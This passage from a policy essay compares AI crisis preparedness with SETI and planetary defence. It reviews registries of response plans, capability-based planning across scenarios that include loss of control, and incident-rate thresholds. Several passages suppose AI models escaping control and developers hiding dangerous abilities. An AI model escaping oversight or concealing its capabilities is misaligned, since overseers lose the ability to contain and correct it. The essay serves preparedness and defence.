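The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. For example, a cloud company might rely on a developer to report an escaped model, while the developer relied on the cloud company to notice it. Organisations might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Mengesha admits that some could file detailed plans that they had neither the ability nor the intention to carry out. Regular exercises would expose some of them.

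Exercises carry over to AI unchanged, as does the need to rehearse near misses and false alarms. They can require very few resources. Gomez and colleagues drew up rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, then worked through ten documented cases on paper. Under the rules, five cases would go to international responders, two would lead to an alert and three would go no further. One of the three concerned an allegation that OpenAI had failed to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. The rules excluded it because AI had not caused the attack, though many people would want to hear about such a failure. Gomez and colleagues were testing their own rules, so the results are better evidence of faults in the rules than of their success.

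SETI researchers have revised their declaration twice in 37 years, and Garrett and colleagues trace the work on the latest version back to 2018. That pace is too slow for AI developers. The 2026 text allows quicker changes by leaving practical advice to separate guidelines and a code of conduct, which the Academy will review periodically. AI developers could copy this division by updating their detailed tests often but changing a threshold only with an outsider's approval.

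Revisions to AI rules now tend to follow events. According to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026), OpenAI said it rewrote its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, adding stronger monitoring and security. Learning from an incident is sensible, but a developer under pressure can weaken a rule as easily as strengthen it.

### An institute modelled on SETI

Some writers would copy SETI's institutions as well as its practices. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, first compared AI with aliens to dismiss the danger. Its *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse Is As Preposterous As Preparing for an Alien Invasion* (Omaar, 2023) called warnings of human extinction "catastrophizing". Castro's later *Policymakers Should Use the SETI Model to Prepare for AI Doomsday Scenarios*, from the same think tank, still treats both risks as hypothetical and unprovable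 but draws a more useful conclusion. It points out that scientists responded to the possibility of aliens by agreeing on how to look for them, without letting it paralyse policy on radio or space exploration.

Castro proposes a Search for Artificial General Intelligence Institute. It would seek agreement on the signs of AGI, how to test for it and what to do if someone finds it. Developers would cooperate voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report researchers who hid their results. He prefers this to an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, because he thinks such an agency would manage a danger before anyone knows whether it is possible. He presents the institute as a compromise between people who think AGI is near and those who doubt it will ever come.

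The AI researchers Edmon Begoli and Amir Sadovnik make a similar case in the last essay of Schneier, Sanders and colleagues' *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side* (2025). SETI researchers could begin searching because they had decided what to look for, such as narrowband signals. AI researchers have no agreed definition of AGI, so Begoli and Sadovnik would start by defining it. They would then design new tests, since a machine may score very well on a human intelligence test and still fail at much simpler tasks. They also want internationally recognised procedures for safety and for questions such as what rights an AI might have. They concede that the comparison is limited, because people are building AGI and it may emerge over years or decades.

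An institute that looked only for AGI would miss dangers that have already appeared. Castro wrote that the models available at the time were not the ones causing fear of catastrophe, but OpenAI has since released a model that it rates Critical for cyberattacks. Voluntary cooperation is also less promising than in SETI, because a developer who hides a new ability may gain a lead over competitors, while an astronomer who hides a signal gives up the credit for an extraordinary discovery. Shared tests and a route for whistleblowers would still be valuable, especially if the institute tested for specific dangerous abilities without waiting for a definition of AGI.

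### Planning by response capability

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that thresholds are a poor basis for government planning. Officials may disagree about where a threshold lies or whether a model has crossed it, and the dispute can prevent them from acting together. The paper proposes that they instead work out what they would need to be able to do in many different crises.

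Experiments on climate cooperation provide some support. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave 240 people at an Australian university $40 each and divided them into groups of six. Over ten rounds, players could pay into a common fund, and if it ended below a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of what they had kept.

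| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that paid in at least $120 |
|---|---|
| It was exactly $120 | 9 of 10 |
| It was between $0 and $240 | 3 of 10 |
| As above, then narrowed halfway to between $84 and $156 | 4 of 10 |
| As above, then narrowed halfway to between $108 and $132 | 7 of 10 |

A narrower range gives each player more reason to contribute. If a group has paid in $120, each player has $20 left on average and, under either the widest or the narrowest range, faces an even chance of disaster. A player who keeps one more dollar can expect to end up with 55 cents of it. Disaster would take $18 of the average player's remaining money. Under the widest range, paying in the dollar reduces the chance of disaster by only 1 in 240, which is worth 7.5 cents to that player. Under the narrowest range, it reduces the chance by 1 in 24, which is worth 75 cents, more than the 55 cents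 from keeping the dollar, so contributing makes sense even for a selfish player.

The narrow warning raised contributions significantly, but with only ten groups per condition, the improvement in success rates could be due to chance. The experiment resembles only one of the disputes about AI, the one over how capable a model must be before it is dangerous. Nobody knows that threshold exactly, much as the players did not know how much effort would prevent a disaster. A neutral judge with good tests could settle some of the separate disputes over whether a model has crossed an agreed line. Agreement also does not guarantee action, as SMPAG's decision to wait on 2024 YR4 showed.

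Mengesha and colleagues built a library of nearly 30 scenarios, covering loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. To avoid collecting only the scenarios they thought likely, they described each class of scenario by three questions, each with two possible answers. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many people have the technology, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The answers combine in eight ways, and the team sought a scenario for each.

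They also listed 65 capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as containing a deployed model. The raters ask three yes-or-no questions about a capability in a given scenario:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government manage it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?

They then score its effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3. They never add the two scores together, so governments with different priorities can apply different decision rules to the same scores. For example, cutting off some of a cloud company's customers might be fairly effective (2) but cause significant side effects (2). It would pass a "no-regret" rule, which requires some benefit and excludes only severe side effects. It would fail a stricter rule that allows no downside beyond the money and effort of acting.

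In a trial, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government might therefore start preparing before it has settled how likely the dangers are or how much risk it will accept. The ranking changed when they counted only measures that could alter the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing deployed models. Loss of control was especially demanding because a single scenario could require 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, and the response could fail if any one of those 12 was missing.

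That trial covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities. The team did the ratings itself, and nobody rated a capability more than twice, so the numbers illustrate the method and should not guide a budget. "Mobilising institutions" is so broad that it would help a little in almost any crisis, which may explain its high rank. The choice of scenarios can also distort the results. Of 15 scenarios once used for American emergency planning, 12 concerned terrorism, and the list of capabilities was skewed towards it.

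The method also does not specify when to act, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. Officials can use it to establish that a government should be able to cut off an escaped model's computing power, but they must still decide whether a model has escaped. Governments therefore also need thresholds for acting, although they can build many capabilities before agreeing on those thresholds.

One of the cheapest steps the team recommends is choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance. Humanitarian organisations adopted a similar "cluster" system after a poorly coordinated response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, and designated agencies now lead on needs such as shelter, health and telecommunications. The case for copying it is that an AI emergency might at first look like an ordinary computer failure and cross borders before anyone knew the cause, leaving no time to decide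 who was in charge. The same reasoning supports having emergency contacts who answer at any hour and checking early whether governments have the legal power to shut systems down. But relief agencies learn from responding to disasters every year, while the lead institutions for AI would have to get much of their practice from exercises.

### If AI arrives gradually

With AI, there may be no event to prepare for. *AGI is not a milestone* contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and immediately affected world politics. On this view, AGI would have no such obvious moment of arrival. Businesses would take decades to reorganise around it, as they did with electricity, and people could still decide how much power to give it. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore give nobody a reason to act.

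This is a good argument against planning for a single day when AGI arrives, and so far AI has had little effect on employment. It is weaker against thresholds for particular abilities. If a model can break into well-defended networks, attackers can use it on the day they get it, without waiting for the economy to adapt. Toner (2026) recommends replacing "AGI" with the specific milestone expected to cause a change, such as fully automated AI research. *AGI is not a milestone* itself calls for early warning of AI that repeatedly improves itself. METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is relevant to such a warning, although it does not show that self-improvement will run out of control.

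Gradual progress can also lead to sudden events, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, but other harms build up without any such event. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. No single conversation marks the start of that problem. A rule requiring developers to report separate incidents would either miss it or apply every day.

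Banks deal with a similar problem by expecting a certain amount of fraud and raising the alarm when losses exceed a set limit. Gomez and colleagues want AI developers to do the same. If the usual rate were 0.07%, for example, a regulator might ask for a report when the rate passed 0.1% or had risen for several months in a row. Developers would first have to use the same definitions and collect the data continuously. They hold nearly all the data, so without common rules each could decide what rate was normal. Planetary defence and SETI offer no model for this because their procedures begin with a particular object or signal.

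### Whether response plans weaken prevention

Planning for a disaster could take money and attention away from preventing it, or make people less careful. Mengesha accepts that prevention remains the better investment against threats to human survival but argues that it will sometimes fail. Even if safeguards had a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 independent dangerous events, there would be about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) that at least one would get through.

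A quick response can also prevent further harm, as when officials isolate a group of escaped AI agents before they can do more damage. China has a single emergency framework with phases for prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities are extending it to advanced AI, and finds that developers' safety policies fit the first two phases well. The later phases also need early work. According to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a common finding of the institute's research is that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives.

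A response plan is useless after a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to respond, so prevention and early warning should come first for the worst scenarios. Prevention and response also compete for people, because many of the specialists who could analyse an escaped model already work on safeguards at AI companies. Officials might also mistake a registry full of plans for proof that they are prepared, a danger that Mengesha recognises. Governments can reduce these problems by paying for response work from emergency budgets and training more specialists. They should also refuse to let a developer relax a safeguard because it has filed a response plan.
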